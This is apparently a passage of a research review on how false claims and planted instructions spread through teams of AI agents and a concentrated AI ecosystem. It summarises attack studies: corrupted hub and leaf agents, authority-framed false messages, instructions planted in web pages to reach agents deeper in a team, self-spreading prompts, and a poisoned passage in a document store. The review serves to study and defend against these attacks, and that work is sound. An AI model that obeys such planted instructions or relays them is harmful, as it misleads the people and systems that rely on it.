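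In an example with four similar agents and a hub with *g* = 1, each agent gives 20% weight to its own starting view, 20% to the hub and 20% to each of its three peers. The four agents start with the correct hotel limit of 150 euros, while the hub keeps sending 250. After one round, each agent is at 0.2 × 150 + 0.2 × 250 + 0.6 × 150 = 170 euros. The figure rises to 182 after two rounds and about 189 after three, and eventually settles at 200, halfway between the correct limit and the hub's figure.

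The hub's direct share is 0.2, but its final influence is 0.5 because it also acts through the peers. The peers have 60% of an agent's attention, so they pass on 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 a round later, then 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072, and so on. Including the direct share, the sum is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. The other half of each agent's final view consists of 25% from its own starting view and about 8% from each peer's.

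If the hub gets weight *h* from similar agents who all listen to it, its final influence is

*h*/(*h* + *g*)

The weight on peers does not appear in this formula. When all the agents in a team take input from the same hub, consulting each other gives them no protection, because their peers' current views already reflect the hub's. Adding peers helps only if it reduces the weight on the hub. Increasing the number of peers from three to nine, with the same equal split, lowers *h* to 0.08 and the hub's influence to 29%. If the agents give no weight to their starting views, *g* is 0 and the hub's influence is total, however small its direct share.

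The hub has so much influence because its view never changes. Its influence on each of the other four nodes is one half, but would be only one sixth if it mixed views the same way they do.

For other networks, *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives the final views as a matrix formula:

*y*(final) = (I − (I − Θ)*W*)⁻¹ Θ *y*(start)

Here *W* holds the weights that agents give each other, Θ holds their values of *g* on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix. Each agent's final view is a weighted average of all the agents' starting views. The model also applies to one-way pipelines. If each of five successive agents gives 20% weight to its own starting view and 80% to the view of the agent before it, the source's influence on the last agent is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

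### How language models read text

The weakest assumption in the threshold model is that each contact is an independent chance to spread the claim. An agent with *b* = 0.3 that receives a claim from three neighbours should pick it up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But an LLM typically reads all three messages in one input. If they are copies of one text and the model rejects the first, it will probably reject the others, and the chance stays near 30%. If the model treats repetition as confirmation, the chance could be higher than 66%. A message in the same input that contradicts the claim may lower the chance, which the formula doesn't account for.

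The same problem affects repeated contact. The figure of 97% of leaves after ten rounds assumes that each round is an independent draw. If an agent responds to the same text the same way every time, the 30% that accept it in the first round are the only ones that ever will. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, since their output has some randomness and their input changes as the conversation goes on.

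The assumption of equal susceptibility is also doubtful. Xie and colleagues fitted adoption probabilities to attacks on six agent frameworks and got values from 0.22 to 0.985, so a value measured in one system is a poor guide to another. Some false claims are also more likely to be accepted than others, and agents built on the same base model may accept the same ones. Suppose a model always accepts half of all false claims and always rejects the rest, so that its average chance of accepting one is 0.5. If five pipeline stages each had that chance but made independent mistakes, each could stop claims the previous one let through, and about 3% would reach the end. If all five stages run on that model, 50% reach the end, because the later stages accept every claim the first one accepted.

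Fixed weights are the main weakness of the Friedkin-Johnsen model. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model closely fits teams of AI agents, but acknowledges that simple averaging with constant weights leaves out the effects of long-windedness and persuasive language. An attacker who controls a hub also controls its wording. If better wording doubled the hub's weight in the example from 0.2 to 0.4, with the increase taken from the peers' weight, the hub's final influence would rise from one half to two thirds.

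An agent that reads both 150 and 250 euros will probably report one of them, not the 200 that the model gives by averaging. For facts like this, it makes more sense to apply the model to probabilities, as Abedini and colleagues do. The hub's influence of one half then means that each agent eventually has a 50% chance of giving the hub's answer. If the team stops after two rounds, that chance is only 32%.

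## Measurements of how concentrated the AI ecosystem is

Researchers have measured concentration in AI by counting business relationships, models made from other models, downloads, requests and money spent. In most of these counts, a small minority accounts for most of the total. The counts identify hubs well, but almost none measure how quickly a hub's users could replace it.

Most of the studies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the Gini coefficient, or both. The HHI is the sum of the squares of all market shares. If four companies hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. One divided by the HHI gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same value, here 3.3. The Gini coefficient measures inequality among all participants, from 0 if they have equal shares to almost 1 if one has everything. Adding a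 thousand tiny companies to this market would barely change the HHI, but it would raise the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to almost 1.

### The map of companies

The broadest map, by Cen and colleagues, covers about 9,700 organisations and other actors. For each of 36 model providers, their program searched Google for news of partnerships and deals in every month from November 2022 to October 2026. An LLM read each page twice and recorded the pairs of actors it found, the type and direction of their relationship, and whether it was established or only proposed. This produced about 100,000 records. For their analysis, the team excluded people, competitors, ended relationships and any actor with fewer than three records, and counted each relationship at most once per month, however many documents reported it. That left 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

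A test of the program compared 50 random records with the source pages. It confirmed 45, found one error (an established deal marked as proposed) and could not check the other four. The test did not cover the direction of relationships, which matters for any ranking of who supplies whom, and it could not reveal relationships the program had missed.

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most links, but the leader depends on the measure:

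- Google has the most links (1,345) and the highest betweenness, which measures how many of the shortest routes between other actors pass through a node. This is the same idea as a node's load in the overload models.
- OpenAI leads on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from actors that are themselves important.
- NVIDIA reaches the most actors within two steps (1,817).
- TSMC, a chip manufacturer, is the furthest upstream. The score for this treats each supply link as a spring that pulls the supplier one level above its customer.

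Companies differ much less in how many actors they reach within two steps than in how many direct links they have. xAI has 206 links, less than a sixth of Google's total, but within two steps it reaches 1,173 actors, about two thirds as many as Google. The first step often leads to a hub, and the second leads to the hub's partners and customers. However, harm could not spread along many of these paths, because the ranking counts investments and partnerships as well as supply links. For example, Salesforce's venture fund has invested in Anthropic, but an attacker who took over Salesforce would not thereby control the models Anthropic sells.

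The team measured concentration among companies with established relationships, using each company's share of the links:

| Part of the map | Companies | Gini | Share held by top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 51 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 18 |

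By HHI, the 1,204 companies in the models slice are as concentrated as a market of about 28 equal companies. Cen and colleagues treat this as a sign of concentration because 28 is below 36, the number of providers they started from. Some of the inequality comes from their search method, since they searched for news about those 36 and found other companies mainly as their partners. But the method can't explain all of it. If the 36 had equal numbers of links, all to outside companies that shared them equally, the slice would have a Gini of about 0.47 and be as concentrated as a market of about 140 equal companies. The rest of the inequality reflects real differences between companies, or differences in how much the press writes about them.

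The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but not all of its measures support this. The Gini coefficient and the top 10% share have trended upward, but so has the equivalent number of equal companies, which should fall when concentration rises. All three can rise if many small companies join while the largest lose some of their share. The gap between large and typical companies is growing, but the map does not show a few leaders taking over.

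### Looking for chokepoints on the map

To find chokepoints, Cen and colleagues sorted the actors into groups with more internal links than chance would produce, then counted each actor's neighbours in other groups. Google had 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 and NVIDIA 443. Cen and colleagues conclude that these companies keep the network connected and that it is sensitive to their failure.

Ranking companies by their links between groups mostly repeats the ranking by total number of links. About 55% of all links cross between groups, so any company with many links will have many that cross. None of the paper's five analyses removes a company to see which parts of the network become disconnected, as removal experiments in network theory do.

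Counting a company's neighbours can miss how hard the company is to replace. TSMC manufactures chips for both NVIDIA and AMD, and neither could quickly move its most advanced designs to another factory. Yet in the computing slice TSMC has only 27 neighbours outside its group, compared with 165 for NVIDIA and 48 for AMD. The upstream ranking puts TSMC first, but the top five also includes GMI Cloud and IREN, which rent out computing capacity, as many other companies do. Being upstream suggests that a company may be hard to replace, but the map doesn't measure this directly.

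The links also reflect publicity. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months, and an investment is recorded in each, although Microsoft did not make a new investment every month. In February 2026, 31 documents reported NVIDIA's investment in OpenAI, some putting it at up to $100 billion and others at roughly $20 billion. The map gives the link the same weight whatever the amount. Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and LinkedIn supplied about 40% of the pages, and the searches were in English and set to San Francisco, so Chinese suppliers are probably underrepresented.

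### Open models and their descendants

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, allows a more direct measurement because many developers state which model they started from. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses these statements to build a family tree of 685,139 models with 682,785 links. The tree includes 61,386 base models. Most of the others are models with further training (243,502), small add-on modules (270,177) or compressed versions (124,908), and 14,455 are mergers of several models.

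Most models have few or no derivatives, and a small minority have very many. Among models with at least 5 derivatives, the number with *k* derivatives is roughly proportional to 1/*k*^1.92. This implies that about 12% of these models have at least 50 derivatives and about 1.4% have at least 500.

The largest connected family contains 299,490 models, or 43.7% of the network, including Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. One flaw would not necessarily reach 43.7% of open models, for two reasons. First, Wei and colleagues collected data on about 2.56 million models but left out those without usable family links, so the largest family holds only about 12% of all the models they found. Second, two models count as connected if any chain of links joins them, whatever its direction. Merging a descendant of BERT with a descendant of GPT-2 joins the two families, but a flaw in BERT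 still cannot travel back up to GPT-2. The directed reach of each base model would be a better measure of risk.

Derivatives seldom displace the models they came from. Wei and colleagues looked at what developers did in the 90 days after a derivative appeared, using the index

(*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

where *X* is the number of later models that build on the derivative alone, *Z* the number that build on its parent alone and *Y* the number that build on both. The average was −0.53. If no later model built on both, this would mean about three new models from the parent for every one from the derivative. The test covered only the 29,286 models that had both a parent and derivatives of their own, about 4% of the network. The typical pattern is therefore a star, with many models made directly from one base.

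*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports the same pattern in an earlier snapshot of 1.86 million models, although some families ran to nearly 40 generations. In the 147-member family of IBM's Granite 3.1, the base model had 18 direct descendants, only two of which had descendants of their own. The model with the most direct descendants was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, which is much smaller than the companies at the top of Cen and colleagues' map.

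These family trees probably understate how much models share. Laufer and colleagues could use only the links that developers had recorded, and they treated different sizes of one model as separate families. For example, two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as unrelated even if their developer trained both on much the same data.

### Suppliers and repackagers

A family tree of models shows which ones developers build on, but download counts come closer to measuring what people use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting one download per user per day. For most comparisons it excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, one widely used program downloads a small model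 called OPT-125M whenever its developers run their tests.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. Their share then shrank as hobbyists and online communities began adapting image generators, and by 2025 it was marginal. Concentration fell for several years and started to rise again in 2025. Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, accounted for about 14% of downloads in the final year of the data.

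lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads that year at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. Together with two similar groups, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for over 22%. Such groups compress models or convert them to formats that run on ordinary computers.

Repackaging adds a place where an attacker could tamper with a model. If a repackager's account were compromised, users could receive altered files while the original developer's files stayed clean. This risk is hard to see in a family tree of models, because compressed copies rarely have descendants and so look unimportant. Longpre and colleagues can credit a download either to the repackager or to the developer of the base model. Crediting the repackager shows who could do the most damage through tampered files, while crediting the developer shows who could do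 the most damage through flaws inherited from training.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, while a hobbyist may download ten and use none.

### Frameworks, gateways and embedding models

*ADK Arena* (2026) counted the dependencies among agent frameworks, the software kits programmers use to build AI agents. LangChain had the most dependents, with 14 other frameworks, nearly half of those in the study. LlamaIndex came second with 10. Only five of the 14 had LangChain as a hard dependency, so far fewer than 14 might stop working without it.

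About 74% of the dependencies between frameworks appeared only in the code, which tools that track software packages do not check, and not in the frameworks' own lists of requirements. The biggest shared dependency was pydantic, a general-purpose library for checking data rather than a framework. Incompatible changes to it would affect 75% of the frameworks. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found a similar skew in the software behind 52 LLMs, where only 11% of packages appeared more than ten times.

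There appear to be no published measurements of concentration among gateways or embedding models. This gap is serious because one gateway can hold the API keys for all of a firm's model providers, and replacing an embedding model can take days.

The closest evidence on gateways comes from traffic through one of them, OpenRouter. *State of AI* (2026) analysed 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) from that traffic and found that no single model dominated. But all of the traffic depended on OpenRouter, and the study does not show how many applications would stop working without it.

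Longpre and colleagues report that models that embed or classify text made up about 75% of downloads up to 2022 and about 23% in 2025. They give no separate figure for embedding models. These figures also don't show how many applications use the same embedding model, and they exclude models available only through a provider's service.

A layer can also look well spread out even though everything in it shares one component. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) studied servers reachable from the open internet that ran Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machines. The servers were spread over 4,465 networks, and the largest network held only 8% of the observations. A flaw in Ollama could still expose servers on all of those networks.

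### From concentration to fragility

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. A small number of models supports applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a vulnerability in one model can affect every application that uses it and cause failures in several sectors at once. The report adds that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately trained models seem to process information in similar ways.

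The works cited on the spread of faults are mostly conceptual. They include a philosophical paper on arbitrary decisions, a theoretical model of firms that share an algorithm, research on whether shared components lead different systems to reject the same people, and a taxonomy of systemic risks. These works give good reasons to expect shared faults, but they do not document a failure that spread across sectors. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that there was little research on predicting single points of failure and no reliable way to predict how failures would spread.

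Other arguments that concentration creates systemic risk have the same gap. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a few similar models if current trends continue, which would make those models critical nodes and give the agents common weaknesses. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees concentration among model suppliers as a possible source of systemic risk. It argues that a faulty model would affect every firm using it at once. That is plausible, but it describes a common-mode failure rather than a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that failures occurring together do not prove a cascade. A Gini coefficient also does not show which functions would fail, for how long, or what alternatives exist, and the paper says the consequences depend on all three.

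Concentration measured by traffic or spending can differ greatly from concentration measured by counting links. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that the top three models in a set of popular open-weight models received 70% of the set's requests. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites estimates that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on LLMs in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of 0.28.

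| Study | Unit | HHI | Equivalent number of equal shares | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Reported links, models slice | 0.036 | 28 | 0.873 |
| *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* | Requests, selected open-weight models | 0.202 | 5 | 0.693 |
| *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* | Companies' spending on LLMs | At least 0.28 | Under 4 | Not reported |

The requests are far more concentrated than the links when measured by HHI. They are less concentrated when measured by Gini, mainly because the link data include hundreds of tiny companies. Cen and colleagues expected that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that the market on OpenRouter consolidated when measured in dollars instead of tokens, with concentration among model developers rising by 72%.

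Reported deals also don't reliably show technical dependence, because a company may announce a partnership and barely use the product, or build its main service on a model without telling anyone. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examined code instead. It identified 28,065 public software projects that use Hugging Face's libraries, worked out which models each one calls, and traced those models to their base models and training data. This is much better evidence than reported deals that a fault could reach an application, but it misses applications whose code is private and doesn't count how many people use each application.

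The evidence on how easily customers can replace a model is mixed. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites a finding that only 11% of companies' teams changed provider in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. That could mean switching is hard or that customers were satisfied. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that older models on the gateway OpenRouter lose share because the same applications move to other models, so these applications can switch. But their developers chose a gateway because they wanted that option, and the data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts. People who use chatbots directly are even more flexible. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of tech-savvy users, found that they routinely use two or three assistants.

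A concentrated market can still replace its leader. OpenAI's share of spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. The HHI for the three largest companies barely changed, rising from 0.27 to 0.28. However, customers made that shift over two years, and in an outage they would have only hours. If requests were divided in the same way as spending, the sudden loss of a provider with 40% of the market would require the others to handle 67% more than their normal load, by the earlier formula for spare capacity.

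## Experiments on teams of AI agents with one corrupted member

In experiments on small teams of AI agents, a corrupted agent at the centre usually does much more harm than one at the edge. The team's topology alone is less useful for predicting harm, because the harm can differ greatly between teams with the same topology, depending on their software, the model behind the agents and whether anyone can check the corrupted agent's claim.

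### How far one false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues tested six agent frameworks with teams of three or four agents. LangChain and MetaGPT teams worked in a chain, with roles such as product manager, architect, engineer and reviewer. CrewAI and LangGraph teams formed a star, in which a manager handed out the work and collected the results. AutoGen and CAMEL teams formed a mesh, in which all the agents read one shared conversation.

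The false claim was an outdated notice about a change of data source. The researchers added it to the standing instructions of the agent that received the team's incoming work, then recorded the share of agents that had adopted it at each step. An agent counted as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it rejected it.

In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% had. The claim moved down the chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers in a star once the manager adopted it, and reached every agent in the meshes within three steps. Assigning one agent to review the others' work did not reliably stop it.

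These figures show how readily the frameworks pass a claim along. They are weaker evidence that the agents are gullible, because the notice was plausible and appeared where a genuine one would. An agent that cannot check which data source is current has little reason to doubt what another agent tells it.

In a second experiment, which was closer to a real attack, the researchers inserted one false message at the start of a task and counted the attack as successful if the error reached the team's final product. They ran each combination of framework, type of task and wording 60 times. When the message stated the false claim plainly, the error almost never reached the final product, although it did in 47% of MetaGPT's runs on maths problems. When the wording gave the claim false authority or urgency, the error got through in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32–52% of runs in CrewAI.

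Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to undo the longer a team works on them. They counted the rounds that contained the error before someone corrected it, and this count rose from 1.0 for a correction at step 2 to 3.9 for one at step 6. But such a count almost has to rise with time. It shows that a late correction has more to fix, but not whether late corrections fail more often.

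### Hub against leaf

Xie and colleagues planted the claim with either the manager or one of the workers in the two star frameworks. The infection rate was 100% in both frameworks when the claim started with the manager. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

The figures for workers are surprisingly low, given that the worker with the planted claim makes up 25% of a team of four. If the figures are shares of agents, as in the first experiment, either the count excludes that worker or the worker often failed to repeat the claim. LangGraph's manager chooses which worker acts next, and a worker that never gets a turn cannot pass the claim on. This may partly explain why a corrupted agent at the edge of the team appears to do less harm.

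Abedini and colleagues found a smaller gap in a broader test. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and in each round every agent rated how likely each answer was to be correct. One agent had instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer and rebut the others. The researchers used 100 common-sense questions and 100 about choosing the right software tool, and repeated the test with six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

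The experiment used only questions that all the honest agents got right when no liar was present, and measured how often an honest agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one. This happened 65% of the time when the liar was the hub of a star, 33% in a mesh and 24% when the liar was a leaf. The order was the same across the models.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model of gradual influence explained 85–98% of the variation in the agents' stated probabilities, depending on the language model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it only to the earlier rounds, it explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. Those rounds are fairly easy to predict, since the agents' views usually settle before the tenth round.

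The result for the hub combines two disadvantages, because a lying hub in a star is both the best-connected member and the only one the other five agents hear from. In the mesh, an honest agent hears from four honest colleagues as well as the liar. A team whose workers could also consult documents themselves might resist a corrupted hub better than the 65% result suggests.

*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) gives another reason why position matters. Only the orchestrator, the agent that manages the others, has a complete view of the system, so a compromised worker lacks the knowledge to affect much beyond its own task. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system. Attacks that cascaded through the orchestrator succeeded only 28% of the time, but they did the most damage when they worked.

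### Same topology, different results

Xie and colleagues compared hub and leaf agents in only two frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI, both of which are stars. In the experiment with disguised messages, the error reached the final product in 98–100% of LangGraph's runs, compared with a third to a half of CrewAI's. The researchers attribute the gap to how each framework coordinates its agents and routes their messages.

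The choice of model can matter more than the attacker's position. In one of Abedini and colleagues' comparisons, averaged over all three positions, the liar succeeded 49% of the time against Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, and 9% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B. That is about a fivefold difference, while moving the liar from a leaf to the hub raised its success less than threefold.

In *Tipping the Dominos*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a harder kind of attack. They planted instructions in a web page or file that an agent at the edge of the team would read, and counted a success only if another agent deeper in the team carried them out. They used three frameworks, five topologies and three models, with both harmless and harmful instructions. Success rates ranged from 40% to 78%.

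Averaged over the other conditions, the attack succeeded 64% of the time in star networks, 61% in trees, 57% in rings, 54% in chains and 51% in meshes. The success rate varied slightly more between models, at 50% for GPT-4o, 57% for DeepSeek-R1 and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These rates depend on an attacker who knows the team's layout and plans a route through it. When the researchers chose the route at random, harmful instructions succeeded 0–10% of the time. Harmless ones succeeded 14–24% of the time in all but one configuration. Two older attacks that had worked on single agents in 37–77% of trials never got a team to do anything harmful, although an attack on a team had to cause a more serious act than an attack on a single agent to count as a success.

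The attacker's planning matters most in a star. In a separate test, a corrupted agent at the edge sent its instructions to as many agents as possible, with no set route. The text was still very close to the original at the end of the chain (0.90 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1), but none of it reached the farthest agents in the star or the tree. A hub can apparently filter out much of what a leaf sends, unless the attacker tailors the message to get past it. This agrees with the low rates that Xie and colleagues saw from workers. The star can therefore be the most vulnerable topology or one of the safest, depending on what the attacker knows.

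### More links between agents

Extra links between agents help a team survive the loss of members but can also help an attacker reach more agents. *ResMAS* (2026) found that when random agents failed, resilience rose with both the number of agents and the number of links between them, which matches the theory of random removal.

*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied corrupted agents in a system that recommends films. In this system, 100 agents representing users interacted with 50 to 200 agents representing films, and the agents updated their written notes after each interaction. The researchers corrupted a quarter of each group and measured how many honest agents ended up with the planted material in their notes. Most tests used the model Qwen3-235B.

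More links generally helped the material spread, but the effect differed between film agents and user agents. In a misinformation attack, raising the number of films each user handled per turn from one to three increased contamination among film agents from 57% to 75%, while contamination among user agents stayed at 30–32%. In another attack, which entered through the best-connected films, the same change raised contamination from 28% to 82% among film agents and from 50% to 68% among user agents.

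Hu and colleagues suggest that the effect is uneven because an extra link can bring an agent either a false claim or an honest message that leads it to correct its notes. User agents recovered this way more often than film agents. When agents rewrote text, they also repaired passages where an attacker had altered only the wording, but false content survived because they restated it in their own words.

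The study did not check its results for statistical significance across repeated runs, so small differences between settings mean little. A quarter of all agents were also corrupted from the start, so the results describe widespread compromise rather than a team with one bad member.

### Claims that other agents can check

A false claim spreads less easily when the agents reading it can check it against something they already know. *MESA* (2026) corrupted one communication channel at a time in six topologies. On a customer-service task, the average attack success rate ranged from about 35% in a chain to 10% in a mesh. On a debate task, the average rate reached only 7%.

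One corrupted channel could mislead the supervisor of the customer-service team because each agent knew something the others didn't. The debating agents, by contrast, had all read the same question and could judge an answer for themselves. Dividing work among specialists, a common reason for building a team of agents, therefore makes the team easier to deceive.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports an extreme case of resistance. It compared networks of seven LLM agents with networks of seven simpler agents from traditional distributed systems. The LLM agents were more reliable across the topologies, even though six of the seven were malicious, compared with two or three in the traditional networks. A likely explanation is that an LLM can often work out the answer alone and so does not need an honest majority. That advantage would disappear for a claim that reasoning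 cannot confirm or refute, such as Xie and colleagues' notice about a data source.

### Whether hierarchies resist faults better

The danger of a corrupted hub seems to conflict with an earlier finding that hierarchical teams are the most robust. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested teams running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and made an agent faulty by rewriting its role or inserting errors into its messages. Accuracy fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in chains.

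Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask and can discard a bad one. Their explanation implies that a hierarchy will cope well with a bad worker, but it depends on the higher-level agent being sound, so it doesn't cover a bad manager. The two findings could therefore both be right.

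*Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) directly tests whether a corrupted agent's role matters by corrupting different members of the same teams in turn. The teams received 159 harmful requests. With no corrupted member, the attack success rate in the hierarchy was 19.5%. Corrupting the synthesiser, which combines the other agents' work, raised the rate to 52.8%, while corrupting one of the analysers that supply the synthesiser raised it only modestly.

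In the chain, the rate rose from 17.6% to 42.8% when the corrupted agent was the solver. Corrupting the agents that verify, correct or decide on the answer changed it less, so the most dangerous member of a chain is not necessarily the one that makes the final decision. In the worst case for each structure, the rate rose by 33 percentage points in the hierarchy and 25 in the chain, which reverses Huang and colleagues' ranking.

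In Xie and colleagues' figures for LangGraph, the infection rate depends heavily on whether the faulty agent is random or chosen by an attacker. If a fault is equally likely to strike the manager or any of the three workers, the average infection rate is (100 + 3 × 9.7)/4, or 32%. If an attacker can choose the manager, the rate is 100%. Network theory has the same contrast between random and targeted removal of nodes.

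Position explains only part of the conflict. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left every agent uncorrupted but made some messages between them arrive late, incomplete, altered or not at all. In more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, flat teams succeeded 53.0% of the time under these faults, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%.

Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from the stage where agents pass their evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. When those messages went missing, flat teams succeeded about 67 percentage points more often than the others. At the two earlier stages tested, the difference was under 0.7 points. The flat teams did better because the evidence could take another route. The hierarchy that Huang and colleagues describe also had several versions reaching the top. The protection seems to come from how many independent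 versions reach the agent that decides, rather than from who reports to whom.

Replacing the model in this experiment rescued only 0.2–4.5% of the failed runs, while switching to a flat team rescued 19–27%. Liang and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they studied a different type of fault. A better model can reject a false instruction but cannot supply evidence that never arrived. When part of a message was missing, 76% of the resulting failures produced no immediate warning.

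| Study | Fault | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Faulty agent | Hierarchy: accuracy down 5.5% | Chain: accuracy down 23.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Damaged messages | Flat team: 53.0% success | Hierarchy: 3.2% success |
| *MESA*, customer service | One corrupted channel | Mesh: 10% attack success | Chain: about 35% attack success |
| Liang and colleagues | Planted instructions with a planned route | Mesh: 51% attack success | Star: 64% attack success |

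Well-connected teams do best in three of the four studies, but no topology does worst in all four. No one appears to have directly replicated Huang and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models. The closest studies suggest that Huang and colleagues' ranking holds when a bad worker reports to a sound manager who can compare several answers, but that it gives no reason to expect a team to withstand an attack on the manager.

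### Self-spreading prompts and newer models

In 2024, researchers showed that a malicious prompt could spread by itself if it made each model that read it pass it on. Gu and colleagues used a single image in *Agent Smith*, which spread among agents that could read pictures. Lee and Tiwari used text passed between LLMs in *Prompt Infection*. These experiments differ from those on false claims because an agent can spread the prompt just by copying it, without accepting any claim as true.

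A similar attack called CORBA, which blocks agents from working, reached nearly all agents within 20 turns in its original test. When Hu and colleagues adapted it to film recommendations, they expected it to spread less because the agents revise their notes after each interaction, which can partly erase the prompt. It still spread, and it spread faster when users handled more films per turn.

Newer models often resist these attacks better. Hu and colleagues repeated their misinformation attack with four other models and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were harder to contaminate than the rest. They think these two models know more about the world and so have more chances to notice and correct a false claim.

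Newer models are not always more resistant. GPT-4o was the oldest of the three models that Liang and colleagues tested, and it resisted best. They suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst because it was more inclined to follow structured instructions and complete the task. An agent that follows other agents' instructions more reliably may also be more likely to follow an attacker's. Most results for newer models also concern false claims or planted instructions, so they provide little evidence of how current models handle prompts designed to copy themselves.

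### From test teams to deployed systems

Experiments on small teams probably overstate the danger from an ordinary member, because each member's share of the others' attention falls as the team grows. Abedini and colleagues found that going from four agents to eight generally reduced the liar's success, but by less when the liar was the hub. In their mathematical model, if agents give equal weight to everyone they hear from, the influence of a leaf or a mesh member shrinks towards zero as the team gets much larger, while a hub's does not. The finding about hubs should therefore hold up better in large systems than the high infection rates found in small meshes.

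Many of the highest figures also come from experiments that begin with an agent already corrupted. Xie and colleagues wrote their notice directly into an agent's instructions, so the 100% rate from a manager measures the harm that follows once that manager is corrupted. Liang and colleagues included the break-in, and their planted content took over the agent that read it in 56–94% of trials. But those agents worked at the edge of the system, and an attacker had to know the layout to reach the centre from there.

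Even when the success rate per attempt is low, the chance of at least one success also grows with repeated attempts, as it does in one-way pipelines. At the 28% rate in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, ten independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, unless an operator noticed the early failures. The rate per attempt therefore understates the risk to a system that reads web pages or customer messages all day.

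The experiments also differ in what they count as a successful attack. An agent that repeats a false notice has not yet harmed anyone, and a deployed system may require a person's approval before it deletes a file or sends a payment. But deployed agents may also keep their memories for months and have access to real accounts, which most of these test teams lacked. The experiments can show which members most need protection, but their percentages don't estimate how often real systems will fail.

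The age of the models adds to the uncertainty. Abedini and colleagues published in March 2026, so even the newest models they tested are at least eight months old. Stronger successors may be better at spotting a false answer to a general-knowledge question. The older results are more likely to hold when a claim concerns something only one other agent can see, because stronger models have no such advantage there.

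## Experiments on shared document stores and embedding models

An attacker can corrupt the documents that a team of agents all read without tampering with any of the agents. In experiments, one false passage in a store of millions has often changed the answer to a question the attacker chose in advance. Spoiling answers to questions in general is harder and usually requires knowing which embedding model the system uses. An attacker can also tamper with the embedding model itself, and someone who copies the stored vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the text, can recover part of that text.

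### How a passage reaches the model

To rank passages, the search software compares the question's vector with the vectors of the stored passages. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Suppose vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, and the travel assistant's question about hotel limits became (0.8, 0.6):

| Passage | Vector | Score |
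|---|---|---|
| Travel policy | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| Planted passage with a false limit | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 |
| Guide to booking hotels | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
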